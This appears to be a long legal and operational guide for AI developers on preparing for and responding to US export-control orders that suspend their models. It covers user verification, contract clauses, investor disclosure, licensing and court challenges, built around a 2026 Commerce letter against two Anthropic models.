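Anthropic had less than five hours between receiving the June letter and switching its two models off. That is too little time to build an identity check or renegotiate a contract, so a developer can only use what it already has. The legal file is a sensible place to start because it is the cheapest part of the preparation. Contracts should come after the product work, because a developer shouldn't promise customers anything its product can't do.

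### The legal file

Before each release, a developer should write a short memorandum on the model's status under US export law. It should classify the weights, the source code, remote access and the model's answers separately, giving reasons and the best counter-argument for each classification. Most weights are now probably EAR99, the category for items not on the Commerce Control List. The memorandum can't prevent BIS from sending a letter, but lawyers can use it to check the letter's legal claims the evening it arrives. It's also evidence of good faith if BIS later alleges a violation.

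BIS will classify an item on request. Under BIS's *Part 748*, a developer files the request through the online system SNAP-R, can include up to six items, and must propose and explain a classification. *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* gives BIS 14 days to answer. The two rules conflict on what the answer means. Under § 750.2, it can cover whether the item is subject to the EAR, but under Part 748, nobody may cite it as a government finding on that point. Part 748 also gave AI developers a way to confirm that 4E091, the entry for model weights, did not cover their model. BIS has since deleted that entry, so the procedure no longer serves a purpose.

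To find out whether a foreign customer's prompts count as an export, a developer would need an advisory opinion, BIS's written view of what a rule means. BIS has 30 days to give one. If the question concerns a particular transaction, the developer must supply all available information about the parties and the end use. A favourable answer doesn't oblige BIS to grant a license later.

Asking BIS whether access is an export is risky for a developer. If BIS said yes, the developer would have to screen every foreign user for prohibited destinations and recipients, and would have weakened its best argument against a future letter. The question could also prompt BIS to withdraw its old cloud opinions. A law firm or trade association can ask in general terms instead, since Part 748 requires only contact details for a pure question of interpretation. A developer that plans to copy weights to a data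 centre abroad has more reason to ask in its own name, because copying them there is clearly an export and can't be undone.

These requests are generally confidential under ECRA, but BIS publishes selected opinions without the applicant's name, so the developer should leave out details that would identify the product. The developer should also open a SNAP-R account and draft a license application in advance, because BIS makes formal decisions only on complete applications.

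The file should also include dated evidence of safeguard tests, mainly for arguing about an order after it is issued. HSF Kramer (2026) points out that cooperating before launch did not spare Anthropic an order. Anthropic published its full comparison with other models only on the day the controls ended. A developer could prepare most of a similar comparison before launch by running a fixed set of cyber tasks on its new model, its older models, its competitors' models and the best open model.

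These records may hurt the developer if they show that the new model is far ahead of other models, and having a lawyer commission the tests doesn't make the underlying facts privileged. But without the records, the developer has only its word to offer. To check whether the records are ready, the developer can ask its safety team which version of the safeguards was running on a given day and what tests that version had passed. The team should be able to answer within an hour or two.

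### Telling users apart

To keep serving Americans under an order that covers only foreign persons, a developer has to know which of its users are American. No available method of checking this is good enough on its own.

| Method | What it establishes | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where the user is connecting from | Very low | Misses foreign persons in the United States; users can disguise their location |
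| User's own declaration | The user's claim about their status | Low | False answers |
| Document check | Citizenship from a passport, or permanent residence from a green card | Vendor fees, lost sign-ups and sensitive data to protect | About half of Americans have no valid passport |
| Certificate from a business customer | The status of the customer's named staff | Legal work on both sides | The list goes out of date, or the customer passes access on to its own users |

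Civil penalties under the EAR don't depend on fault, so a developer that relies on a false declaration could still have to pay. A driving licence doesn't prove that someone is a citizen or permanent resident, because states also issue licences to people who are neither.

The developer also has to decide when to verify customers. Checking everyone at sign-up loses customers every day, while waiting for an order means the product is offline for days or weeks. A reasonable compromise is to offer optional verification and collect certificates from large business customers in advance.

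Access tiers should sort customers by organisation as well as by nationality. A developer that can name an organisation, its users and its purpose can immediately propose a list like the one Commerce approved for Mythos 5. The same system could help with other kinds of order. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that future rules could require technical access controls and stop the company from serving customers linked to China.

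Regional switches are simpler. They should work separately for each country, product and cloud platform, so that an order from one European regulator doesn't take the model offline across the continent. A developer that sells through Amazon, Google or Microsoft needs those companies to apply the same switches, because it may not know who their customers are.

#### Privacy law

The EU's data protection regulation lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU law or a member state's law. A letter from the US Commerce Department therefore doesn't qualify. The developer would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests and show that it collected no more than it needed. Comparing a user's face with a passport photograph may also involve biometric data, which has stricter protection. Illinois requires written consent for face scans, and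 individuals there can sue for $1,000 or more. California classes citizenship and immigration status as sensitive personal information.

A developer can reduce these risks by having an outside company inspect the document, return only the result and date, and delete the image. A government can demand any database of users' nationalities, and hackers can steal it, so it also helps for the developer to hold as little of this data as possible.

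#### Discrimination law

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status and sets damages of at least $4,000 for each violation. It exempts checks and exclusions that federal law requires. The federal civil rights statute 42 U.S.C. § 1981 also protects non-citizens' right to make contracts, although appeals courts disagree about whether that protection covers discrimination by private companies.

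A developer can therefore build the check early, but should be careful about excluding foreign users in the United States before an order requires it. Any exclusion should match the order's wording, so that it doesn't shut out permanent residents unnecessarily, and should end when the order does.

#### Testing the controls

Controls are most likely to fail through old connections. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises Anthropic's customers to look for indirect access through internal tools, automated agents, model aliases and secondary platforms. An alias is a name such as "latest" that automatically sends requests to the newest model. A developer can also check for indirect access by cutting off a test group and counting how many of the group's requests the model still answers an hour later. Batch jobs and agents that were already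 running deserve particular attention.

Commerce may not accept a developer's method of verifying users even if it works, because the June letter gave no standard for verification and BIS has not published one for AI models. A developer should describe its method to BIS and ask for written agreement before relying on it to restore access.

### Foreign employees who handle weights

Under the deemed-export rule, an order can apply to a developer's own foreign staff, as the June letter did. Hiring only US citizens to avoid this problem would usually be illegal.

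The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. The EAR do not treat any of these people as foreign persons, so export law is no reason to reject them. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that it had combined export checks with checks on the right to work and demanded extra documents from permanent residents. The department also sued SpaceX that year for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, but dropped the case in 2025.

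The Act offers less protection to someone on a work visa, who is a foreign person under the EAR. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still applies and forbids discrimination by national origin, so an employer can't treat a naturalised American differently because she was born in China. Employers who prefer visa holders also risk legal claims, since the Ninth Circuit held in *Rajaram v. Meta* (2024) that § 1981 protects US citizens from hiring discrimination.

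A developer should therefore restrict access to particular files and leave its hiring rules alone. It can ask everyone who will handle weights the same questions about status, after making a job offer and separately from the right-to-work check. With the answers, it can prepare:

- a list of everyone who can open, copy or run the weights, kept by project and updated when people change teams;
- one control that removes a whole group's access, including shared passwords and copies on test machines;
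- enough cleared or otherwise eligible staff on each shift to secure the model and repair its safeguards;
- other paid work for the people who lose access.

For several types of work visa, the employer must certify on the immigration form whether it needs an export license to share technology with the worker. A new letter could make an accurate certification out of date, so the company's immigration and export lawyers should share a list of the people affected. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the prospectus also warns that Anthropic could receive worse treatment in visa decisions for its staff.

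The plan must cover use of the model as well as access to its weights. Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). If an order bars foreign engineers from using the newest model, they lose a tool as well as access to files. A developer should check that these engineers can do their jobs with the older model. It can test the whole plan by removing the foreign staff's access for a day and seeing what work stops.

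### Bypass reports and government contacts

A developer needs one public address for bypass reports and someone on duty at all hours to read them. Whoever is on duty should be able to reproduce a reported bypass, rate its severity on a written scale and test the same prompts on other models. A first assessment within a day is a reasonable target, but a bypass that works on many kinds of harmful request needs action sooner.

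The hardest choice is what to do while the facts are unclear. A developer can prepare measures short of withdrawing the model, such as blocking more cyber requests, suspending new accounts or limiting the model to verified customers. An executive on duty should have authority to use any of them without a board meeting. Stricter filters will annoy customers whose requests are harmless, but the developer can remove them within hours.

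In its contracts with major partners, a developer should ask them to report any serious bypass they find to the developer before they tell the government, or at the same time. It shouldn't forbid partners from contacting officials. Such a ban might be unenforceable, and it would look terrible if a partner's report to the government became public.

The developer should know whom to call at BIS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The June 2026 executive order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they check and fix software flaws. Anthropic later agreed to join, according to Spencer Fane. Each contact should meet the developer's technical staff before any dispute arises, and the developer should check the contact list every few months because officials change jobs.

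Some of the discussion may be classified. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers to work out which staff need security clearances for government evaluations. Clearances are normally open only to US citizens, so a developer whose best safeguards engineer is not a US citizen needs a second expert who can be cleared to read the findings.

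The company's most prominent executive may not be its best negotiator. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce addressed the letter ending the controls to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Dario Amodei, whom the administration had criticised. A developer can easily choose in advance a deputy and a technical team who can travel to Washington.

### A tested fallback model

In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models. A differently filtered version of a developer's newest model is a poor fallback, since an order is likely to cover both versions, as the June order did. An older model is safer, and customers with critical services should also consider a model from another company. The Defense Department said in June that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune reported.

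Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of switching models. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but Anthropic said early customers needed fewer attempts per task with it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. If a task took three attempts on Opus and one on Fable, and each attempt used about the same number of tokens, Opus would cost more.

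The developer should run each large customer's typical tasks on the older fallback model and compare errors, speed and refusals. It should also confirm that it has enough computing power to serve everyone on that model at once. Customers have their own checks to make before switching, and Greenberg Traurig mentions data-handling restrictions, customers' commitments to their own clients, and sector rules. A hospital, for example, may have to validate the older model before doctors can use it.

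The test should include an actual switch when usage is low, with a record of when each system switched and to which model. An untested fallback often fails because of small incompatibilities. For example, the older model might return dates in a different format, and an insurer's claims system might then reject every file.

### Contract clauses

Once a developer knows what it can keep running, it can decide what to promise. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent performance. Spencer Fane notes that only some of these clauses mention government action, and recommends terms written specifically for the sudden loss of a model.

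American contract law gives a provider some protection if a government order makes performance impracticable. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code excuses a seller who complies with an order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. Courts might reason the same way about an AI service. But the June letter did not forbid service to Americans, so an American customer could argue that Anthropic's inability to identify its users, rather than the order, caused the loss of service. Anthropic could answer that nobody had needed to check users' identities in this way before. That answer will be weaker next time, because developers now know what an order can require.

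Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, considered its loss of access a breach of contract, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*.

#### Why an 18-day shutdown falls between the usual remedies

Service contracts usually offer credits for short outages. A promise of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. An 18-day shutdown reduces that month's availability to 40 percent, but credits are often capped at part of one month's fee, and many contracts give none for events outside the provider's control.

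Termination rights are meant for much longer failures. A customer that alleges a serious breach often has to give the provider 30 days to fix it, and force majeure clauses commonly allow termination only after 30 days or more. In June the model would have returned before either period ended, so the customer could have had to keep paying for a service it couldn't use, with no right to terminate.

#### A sample suspension clause

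In plain words, a clause that fills this gap could provide the following:

1. The provider may suspend a model for users covered by a binding government order. It may suspend other users only while it has no reasonable way to tell them apart.
2. Within 24 hours, the provider tells the customer which models and users are affected, unless the law forbids it.
3. Within the same 24 hours, the provider offers a named fallback model. The customer pays the fallback's price for what it uses, and nothing for the suspended model.
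4. If the suspension reaches day 8, the provider repays the customer's costs of moving work to another model since day 1, up to one week's fees.
5. From day 15 until its access returns, the customer may end the affected service and recover prepaid fees. From day 45 it may end the whole contract.
6. Neither side owes further damages, unless the provider brought about the order by breaking a commitment to the government.

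Suppose a customer normally pays $2,000 a day for a model, and the fallback costs half as much. The model goes offline on the evening of Friday 12 June, so Saturday is day 1. The customer spends $12,000 on engineers to adapt its software, and uses the fallback until the order ends on 30 June, day 18.

The provider would normally have earned $36,000 from this customer over the 18 days. It earns $18,000 from the fallback and repays the $12,000 on day 8, which leaves $6,000, a shortfall of $30,000. With 500 such customers, it gives up $15 million. The provider is probably more worried about 27 June, day 15, when all 500 customers can leave and nobody knows how long the order will last. A provider would therefore ask for the right to terminate to start on day 30, and might accept higher migration payments in return.

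The customer saves $18,000 in fees and recovers all its engineering costs. Under an ordinary contract that capped credits at a quarter of the monthly fee, it would have received at most $15,000, or nothing if the contract excluded government action. But the clause wouldn't cover $50,000 in refunds owed to the customer's own customers, so it needs similar terms in its contracts with them.

If all the customer's users are American, the first term may be worth more to it than the money. The customer could certify its users' status to the provider and demand that the provider restore access within days. The provider would want the customer to cover any penalty if the certification was wrong.

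#### Details worth negotiating

The suspension should end when the customer's own access returns, which may be later than the day the order ends, as happened with Fable 5.

Subscriptions need a separate rule for fees. Until 22 June, Anthropic included Fable 5 in several subscription plans at no extra cost, so a refund of "the price of the suspended model" would have given those subscribers nothing for the first ten days. The contract could instead assign the newest model a fixed share of the subscription price.

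The provider and customer should decide whether an informal government request counts as government action. The provider will want to be free to comply, while the customer will object that nobody forced the provider to stop. They could agree that a request triggers the notice and fee terms but lets the customer end the contract sooner.

A model may also return changed, as Fable 5 did with its stricter classifier. Spencer Fane suggests that the contract state whether such a change counts as a material change in the service. A customer that uses the model to find bugs could reasonably ask for a trial period after its return, with a right to end the contract if too many requests fail.

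Spencer Fane also recommends that providers declare no export control action is pending or threatened against their models. A provider should try to keep the word "threatened" out of that declaration, because the White House's reported threat of export controls would have stopped Anthropic from safely making it when it released Fable 5. A provider could instead promise prompt notice of binding orders.

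### Disclosure to investors

US securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks in a prospectus and in regular reports, and to report certain events on Form 8-K within four business days, but it doesn't require them to announce every important event as it happens. Form 8-K has no specific item for government letters, though a letter may trigger another item, for example by ending a major contract. Investors can also sue over a misleading statement. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone doesn't violate Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, but a half-truth can. The standard for a prospectus is stricter, because investors can sue if it omits a material fact that the rules required.

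A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A 5 percent chance of losing a company's only model is probably material, though the same chance of losing one minor product may not be.

A government order can arrive after a company has drafted its prospectus, as happened with Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic submitted its prospectus confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, 11 days before the letter. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. By then the company could describe the June order as a past event. According to Stanciuc, it also listed as risks the government's review of models before release, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possibility that it would face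 enforcement when its competitors did not.

Warnings to investors should separate past events from future risks. If a company has already received a letter but warns only that the government "could" restrict its products, investors may claim that the warning misled them. Federal appeals judges in California have let similar claims proceed against Alphabet and Facebook over data-security problems.

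The chip companies disclosed their letters quickly. Nvidia told investors about its 2022 letter within five days and about the H20 requirement within six, while Synopsys suspended its forecasts at once. These companies described the products and countries affected and estimated the loss where they could, but did not publish the letters. A model developer could do the same, and also say whether American users still have access and which models remain online.

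The government's confidentiality rules for export licensing mainly bind officials, so a company can usually disclose a letter it has received. It can't reveal any classified part of the letter, but it can still report that it has stopped selling a product and how much this will cost. Lawyers should quickly agree on the wording of the disclosure with the agency, because customers will notice the shutdown long before the negotiations end.

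An informal request or a threatening phone call is harder to judge. The company may not have to announce it, but it can't keep repeating a launch date or sales forecast that it no longer believes. It should also stop directors and employees who know about the request or call from trading its shares. Before giving selected customers advance warning, it should get their agreement to keep the information confidential and not to trade on it.

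## Responding in the first hours and days after an order

A developer that receives an order like the one of 12 June has to stop the access it covers before anyone knows whether the order is lawful. The steps below are written for a US letter that arrives on a Friday evening, as that one did, but most of the first day's work would be the same for a European order.

### The first two hours

#### Who decides, and whether the order is real

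One executive should have authority to switch the model off. It shouldn't be the chief executive, who may be on the phone to officials, as Dario Amodei was that afternoon. The general counsel and the head of engineering should get on a call together. Engineers should start preparing the shutdown while the lawyers check the letter.

Commerce sends is-informed letters privately, as Just Security notes, so a company can't look one up. A lawyer should call a BIS official on a number the company already has, not one printed in the letter, and ask who signed it and whether it is in force.

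A phone call can also be binding, because section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS give notice orally and follow up in writing within two working days. If an official calls with a demand, the company should ask whether the call is a notice under the EAR and, if so, under which section. If it isn't, the call is an informal request and the company can still negotiate.

If the letter looks genuine but nobody at BIS answers, the company should still pause the model. For a model that earns $10 million a day, each hour of the pause would lose about $417,000 in revenue, which is little more than the maximum civil penalty for one small violation.

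#### Reading the order

| Question | The June letter | What to check in a new letter |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Does the name also cover older versions, customised copies or aliases? |
| Which acts? | Exports, reexports, in-country transfers and their "deemed" equivalents | Does the letter mention remote access or use? |
| Which people? | Every foreign person, including Anthropic's staff | Does it exempt permanent residents or customers' foreign staff? |
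| From when? | Immediately | Must jobs that are already running stop? |
| Until what? | "Until further notice" | Who can end it, and in what form? |

Small differences in wording can change which models an order covers. The sentence that Bloomberg News quotes from the June letter covers "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include the Mythos model that Anthropic gave to selected firms in April. But Harvard Law Review quotes another passage that names only the two new models, and Anthropic left its others running. A lawyer should look for a definition like that before the company switches off anything else.

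Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the June letter was to stay in force until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter. Under that wording, an official's assurance by phone or a post on social media would not be enough for a developer to turn a model back on.

#### Why companies comply first and argue later

The maximum civil penalty under ECRA is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. The fixed amount normally rises with inflation each January. It didn't in 2026 because a government shutdown left a gap in the inflation data, as Baker McKenzie explains. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

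The fixed amount is the main danger for a company that sells cheap subscriptions. Twice the value of a $20 subscription is $40, so the higher fixed amount of $374,474 applies. If BIS treated each foreign user as one violation, serving 1,000 of them for an evening could expose the company to about $374 million in penalties. BIS has not published a way of counting violations for remote access. It would probably not seek the maximum from a company that was trying to comply.

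However, BIS has been imposing large penalties. In its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. In February 2026 it also fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million, the most the law allowed in that case.

A denial order could do more damage than a fine. It bars a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, so it could affect every model the company offers abroad. BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without hearing from the company first.

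A company that complies can still argue later that the order was invalid. If it keeps serving foreign users instead, it has to win that argument to avoid penalties. Executives who sincerely believed that prompting a model is not an export might have a defence to a criminal charge, but that belief would not protect the company from a civil penalty.

#### Full shutdown or something narrower

When an order's wording is unclear, the safest course is to switch the model off for everyone, then restore access for each group of users once the company confirms that the order doesn't cover them. The company should restore a group only if it has records of who the users are and a written legal reason why the order doesn't apply to them. A bank that has certified a list of American staff might get its access back that night, but consumers who signed up with only an email address can't, because the company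 has no record of who they are.

If a full shutdown continues, American customers may blame the developer for an outage the order did not require. The executive in charge should therefore set a time, perhaps the next morning, to review which groups still lack access and why.

Some workarounds carry too much legal risk to try. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764* prohibits any action intended to evade an order, which could include offering the same model under a new name. Developers can still move customers to an older model that the order doesn't cover.

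### The first day

The company should immediately notify the cloud platforms that resell the model. Part 764 also prohibits anyone from aiding a violation, or from servicing an item while knowing that a violation is about to occur. A platform that knows about the letter and keeps serving foreign users could be liable too.

#### Telling customers and staff

Anthropic told customers on the evening of the order which models it was switching off, that the others still worked and that it disagreed with the decision. Customers need the first two facts most. A short notice is enough:

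"At 9:40 p.m. today we switched off Model X for all users because of a US government order. Our other models are still available. Requests to Model X will return an error unless you choose another model. We will post an update by noon tomorrow."

The notice shouldn't predict when the model will return. Support staff shouldn't suggest that a foreign customer use an American affiliate's account, because that could count as helping the customer break the order.

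Before foreign employees lose access, their managers should tell them which files and tools they can't use, that the restriction comes from the order, and that their pay is unaffected. Eligible staff need a separate channel for repair work, since sending a foreign colleague the model's source code could be an export. Everyone should know who may speak to officials and journalists.

#### Records

Greenberg Traurig advises Anthropic's customers to keep records of when they suspended access and which model they used instead. The developer needs the same records, along with the time the letter arrived, the time each system stopped and the results of test requests made afterwards. It should also stop any automatic deletion of relevant messages and logs.

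Two people should join every call with officials and write down what each side asked for. White House officials and people close to Anthropic still disagree about what the government requested on 12 June, and a dated note would be better evidence than memory. Notes are safer than recordings because California and some other states require everyone's consent to record a call.

The company should check its facts before telling BIS anything. Under Part 764, its statements to BIS remain in effect, and it must correct them in writing as soon as it learns of a material change. If it reports that access ended at 10 p.m. and then learns that an automated job ran until midnight, it must tell BIS immediately.

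### The first week

#### Asking for clarification

A formal advisory opinion can take 30 days, so the company should write directly to the official who signed the letter. Narrow questions are more likely to get quick answers. For example, the company could ask whether permanent residents may use the model, or whether BIS will accept a business customer's signed list of American staff. It should avoid asking whether prompting is an export, and it shouldn't treat a lack of reply as permission.

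A company should ask separately for the criteria for rescinding the requirement, restoring public access and granting a license, as four Members of Congress did in June. It may qualify for a license long before officials are ready to withdraw the order.

#### Applying for a license

A company applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. Heal Security reports that the June letter told Anthropic to cite it in the "Additional Information" field. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application. The time limits add up as follows if the departments disagree at every stage:

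| Day | Stage |
|---|---|
| 0 | BIS registers the application |
| 9 | BIS finishes its first checks and sends the application to the other departments |
| 39 | The departments make recommendations; silence counts as no objection |
| 53 | The chair of the interagency Operating Committee settles any disagreement |
| 58 | Last day for a department to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy |
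| 69 | The Advisory Committee votes |
| 74 | Last day to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs |
| 85 | The Board votes |
| 90 | Last day to appeal to the president |

If BIS had registered an application from Anthropic on Monday 15 June, the departments' recommendations would have been due on 24 July, more than three weeks after the order ended. Time that BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant or checking a foreign recipient does not count toward the processing deadlines. An application does not automatically become a license after 90 days.

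BIS says it took an average of 62 days to process license applications in 2025, compared with 38 in 2023. Exporters report much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days, though the survey had only 31 substantive responses. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) mentions applications that had been pending for one to two years. These findings can be consistent with the official average because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. Given these delays, it is risky for a company's recovery plan to depend on getting a license.

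The developer should still apply for a license in the first week, because a denial would require more explanation than the June letter gave. Before denying a license, BIS must state the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, its specific reasons. It must also say which changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider, and name an official who can discuss them. The applicant then has 20 days to respond.

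A license covers only the parties named in the application, so it can't restore access to a consumer app with millions of foreign users. It is suitable when the developer has a small number of business customers. A license to release technology to a company normally covers that company's regular foreign employees. The developer should state in the application that it does not accept that remote access is an export. It should also check every fact in the application, since a false statement voids the license.

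If hospitals or network defenders depend on the model, the developer can ask BIS to expedite its application. During the 2025 government shutdown, BIS prioritised applications that were urgent for national security or for the safety of life and property, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Applicants had to justify the request in the application and by email. BIS may not offer this procedure in normal times, but the justification would still be worth including.

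#### Exemptions for named users and staff

Commerce can also exempt people by writing another letter. It did this for Mythos 5 after 14 days, far less time than an average license takes. Within the first week, the developer should propose a list of organisations to exempt and explicitly ask that the exemption cover their foreign employees.

The developer should seek an exemption for its own foreign safeguards staff first, because they can help fix the problem that led to the order. The request should name every restricted model, since the June exemption left Anthropic's foreign staff without access to Fable 5.

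After a partial exemption, the company has to keep blocking everyone the exemption doesn't cover. Lutnick's 26 June letter said that other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

#### The administrative appeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* lets anyone directly harmed by a BIS action appeal to the Under Secretary within 45 days. Its list of exceptions doesn't mention is-informed letters, so Anthropic could probably have appealed until 27 July. The order stays in force during an appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. If Anthropic had appealed in June, it would also have been asking Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler to overrule a letter his superior had signed. A developer should still record the appeal deadline on the first day, in case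 talks fail.

### Negotiating a withdrawal

A public product can be fully restored only if the government withdraws the order. The company should first ask officials to describe their concern precisely enough to test, then offer a fix and let CAISI test the fix.

Officials may also want promises about the company's future conduct, as they did from Anthropic. The company is losing money every day, so it may be tempted to accept vague wording. The table lists safer versions of common terms.

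| Term | Risky version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Address security risks" | Test named models monthly against an agreed set of attacks and fix serious bypasses within a stated time |
| End date | None | Twelve months, or earlier if a published rule covers the same subject |
| Breach | Commerce decides alone | Written notice, ten working days to fix the problem, then a reasoned decision by a named official |
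| Other products | All current and future models | Named models only |
| Legal claims | Not mentioned | The company doesn't concede that the order was lawful and keeps its right to sue |

An end date is especially important because the company has a duty to correct earlier statements. BIS could argue that a promise in a letter is a statement of the company's intentions, and that the company must therefore report any change of plan while the promise lasts. A commitment to report misuse can also conflict with privacy law or with promises to customers about their data. Spencer Fane suggests that customers seek compensation for losses if a provider breaks its commitments to the government, so a vague promise could also lead to disputes with customers.

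Even under good terms, Anthropic could keep every promise and still face new controls if circumstances changed. A developer can ask Commerce to agree to reimpose controls only if it has new evidence about the named models, and to share that evidence first. Commerce may refuse, and even if it agrees, it could write a new letter under its general powers. A procedure for breaches therefore mainly gives the developer some warning.

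The company should decide early which terms are worth a longer outage. If the model earns $10 million a day, holding out for another week would interrupt $70 million of revenue. That may be too much to pay for an end date on a monthly testing duty, but it may be worth paying to avoid giving Commerce a say over every future model.

### If some access continued

Some foreign users may still have access after the company thinks it has blocked them. Under Part 764, BIS counts voluntary disclosure in the company's favour when deciding on a penalty, and counts a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against it. The company gets this credit only if BIS's enforcement office receives the disclosure before the government has learned of the problem elsewhere and opened an inquiry. A company that discloses can still be prosecuted.

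A company that served foreign users despite a national security order should use BIS's procedure for significant violations. BIS also has a short procedure for minor violations, but its examples of those are mostly paperwork errors. With senior management's approval, the company sends a brief first notice as soon as possible and a full account within 180 days. In its *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* guidance, BIS recommends reviewing up to five years of related exports.

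Suppose an engineer finds on Sunday that an automated job in Dublin kept using the model for three hours after the shutdown. The company should stop the job, save its logs, find out who received the model's answers and notify BIS, probably on Monday. In the notice, the company can state that it is disclosing a possible violation and doesn't accept that remote access is an export.

A forgotten copy of the weights on a foreign server is more serious if someone sent it there after the order. Once the company knows the transfer broke the rules, it needs BIS's permission even to store or use the copy. BIS says it will normally recommend approval if a company only wants to return an item to the United States. Engineers shouldn't delete the copy until the lawyers have recorded what it was, when it arrived and who could open it.

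## Challenging an order in court

A developer that has obeyed an order can still sue to end it. No court has ruled on a letter restricting an AI model, and the only known suit over the June order came from one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech. The main obstacle is that Congress exempted most decisions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. The remaining claims are that Commerce exceeded its powers under ECRA, or that the order violates constitutional rights to free speech or due process.

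### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadian citizens working from Canada, so the June order covered them directly. Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the order during the case. Legion knew which powers Commerce had used only because Bloomberg had published the letter a week earlier.

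Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It claimed that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and the emergency economic powers law (IEEPA) and violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). War on the Rocks quotes the complaint's claim that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Lutnick had not cited IEEPA, so Legion was probably trying to stop the government from relying on it later. Legion also argued that the models or their answers were "informational materials", which IEEPA protects.

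Legion's complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That wording fits the legal test, because judges in Washington usually treat lost revenue as irreparable only if it threatens a company's survival. But Fable 5 had been on sale for just three days, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. A judge would probably have asked how Legion had come to depend on Fable 5 so quickly. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* quotes Legion's answer that its field depends on "continuous access to the most capable models".

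Anthropic did not join the suit and told reporters it was grateful to the administration. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so its answer would not have been due before 24 August. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported on 31 July that Legion dropped the case once access returned. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane's commentary on the June letter is therefore by a firm that represented a challenger.

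### Who can sue, where, and for what

A plaintiff in federal court must show that the order injured it and that a ruling in its favor would help. This is easy for the developer named in the letter. A customer with foreign staff, like Legion, can also show a direct injury. If a customer had only American staff, the government would argue that the order never forbade them to use the model. The customer could answer that the developer's complete shutdown was the predictable result of the order, and the Supreme Court has accepted injuries that come from a third party's predictable reaction.

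A foreign engineer in California who loses access to her employer's model could also sue, because the Constitution protects people in the United States regardless of citizenship. But courts give the federal government wide latitude to treat non-citizens differently, and she would struggle to show irreparable harm if she were still being paid.

An American plaintiff can generally sue in Washington, D.C., or in its home district. Legion could have sued in northern California but chose Washington, where judges must follow a very restrictive appeals ruling on ECRA. Suing in California would not have made APA review available, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that Congress had barred such review of new export rules on 3-D gun files. But a judge there would have had more freedom on the other claims.

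A temporary restraining order can suspend a government order within days, but it normally lasts 14 days and can be extended once. A preliminary injunction lasts until the final judgment. To get one, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favour an injunction. Anthropic won its California injunction against the supply-chain designation 17 days after suing, and a final judgment after 171 days. If it had sued Commerce on Monday 15 June and the case had moved at the same pace, it would have won an injunction on 2 July, two days after Commerce withdrew its order.

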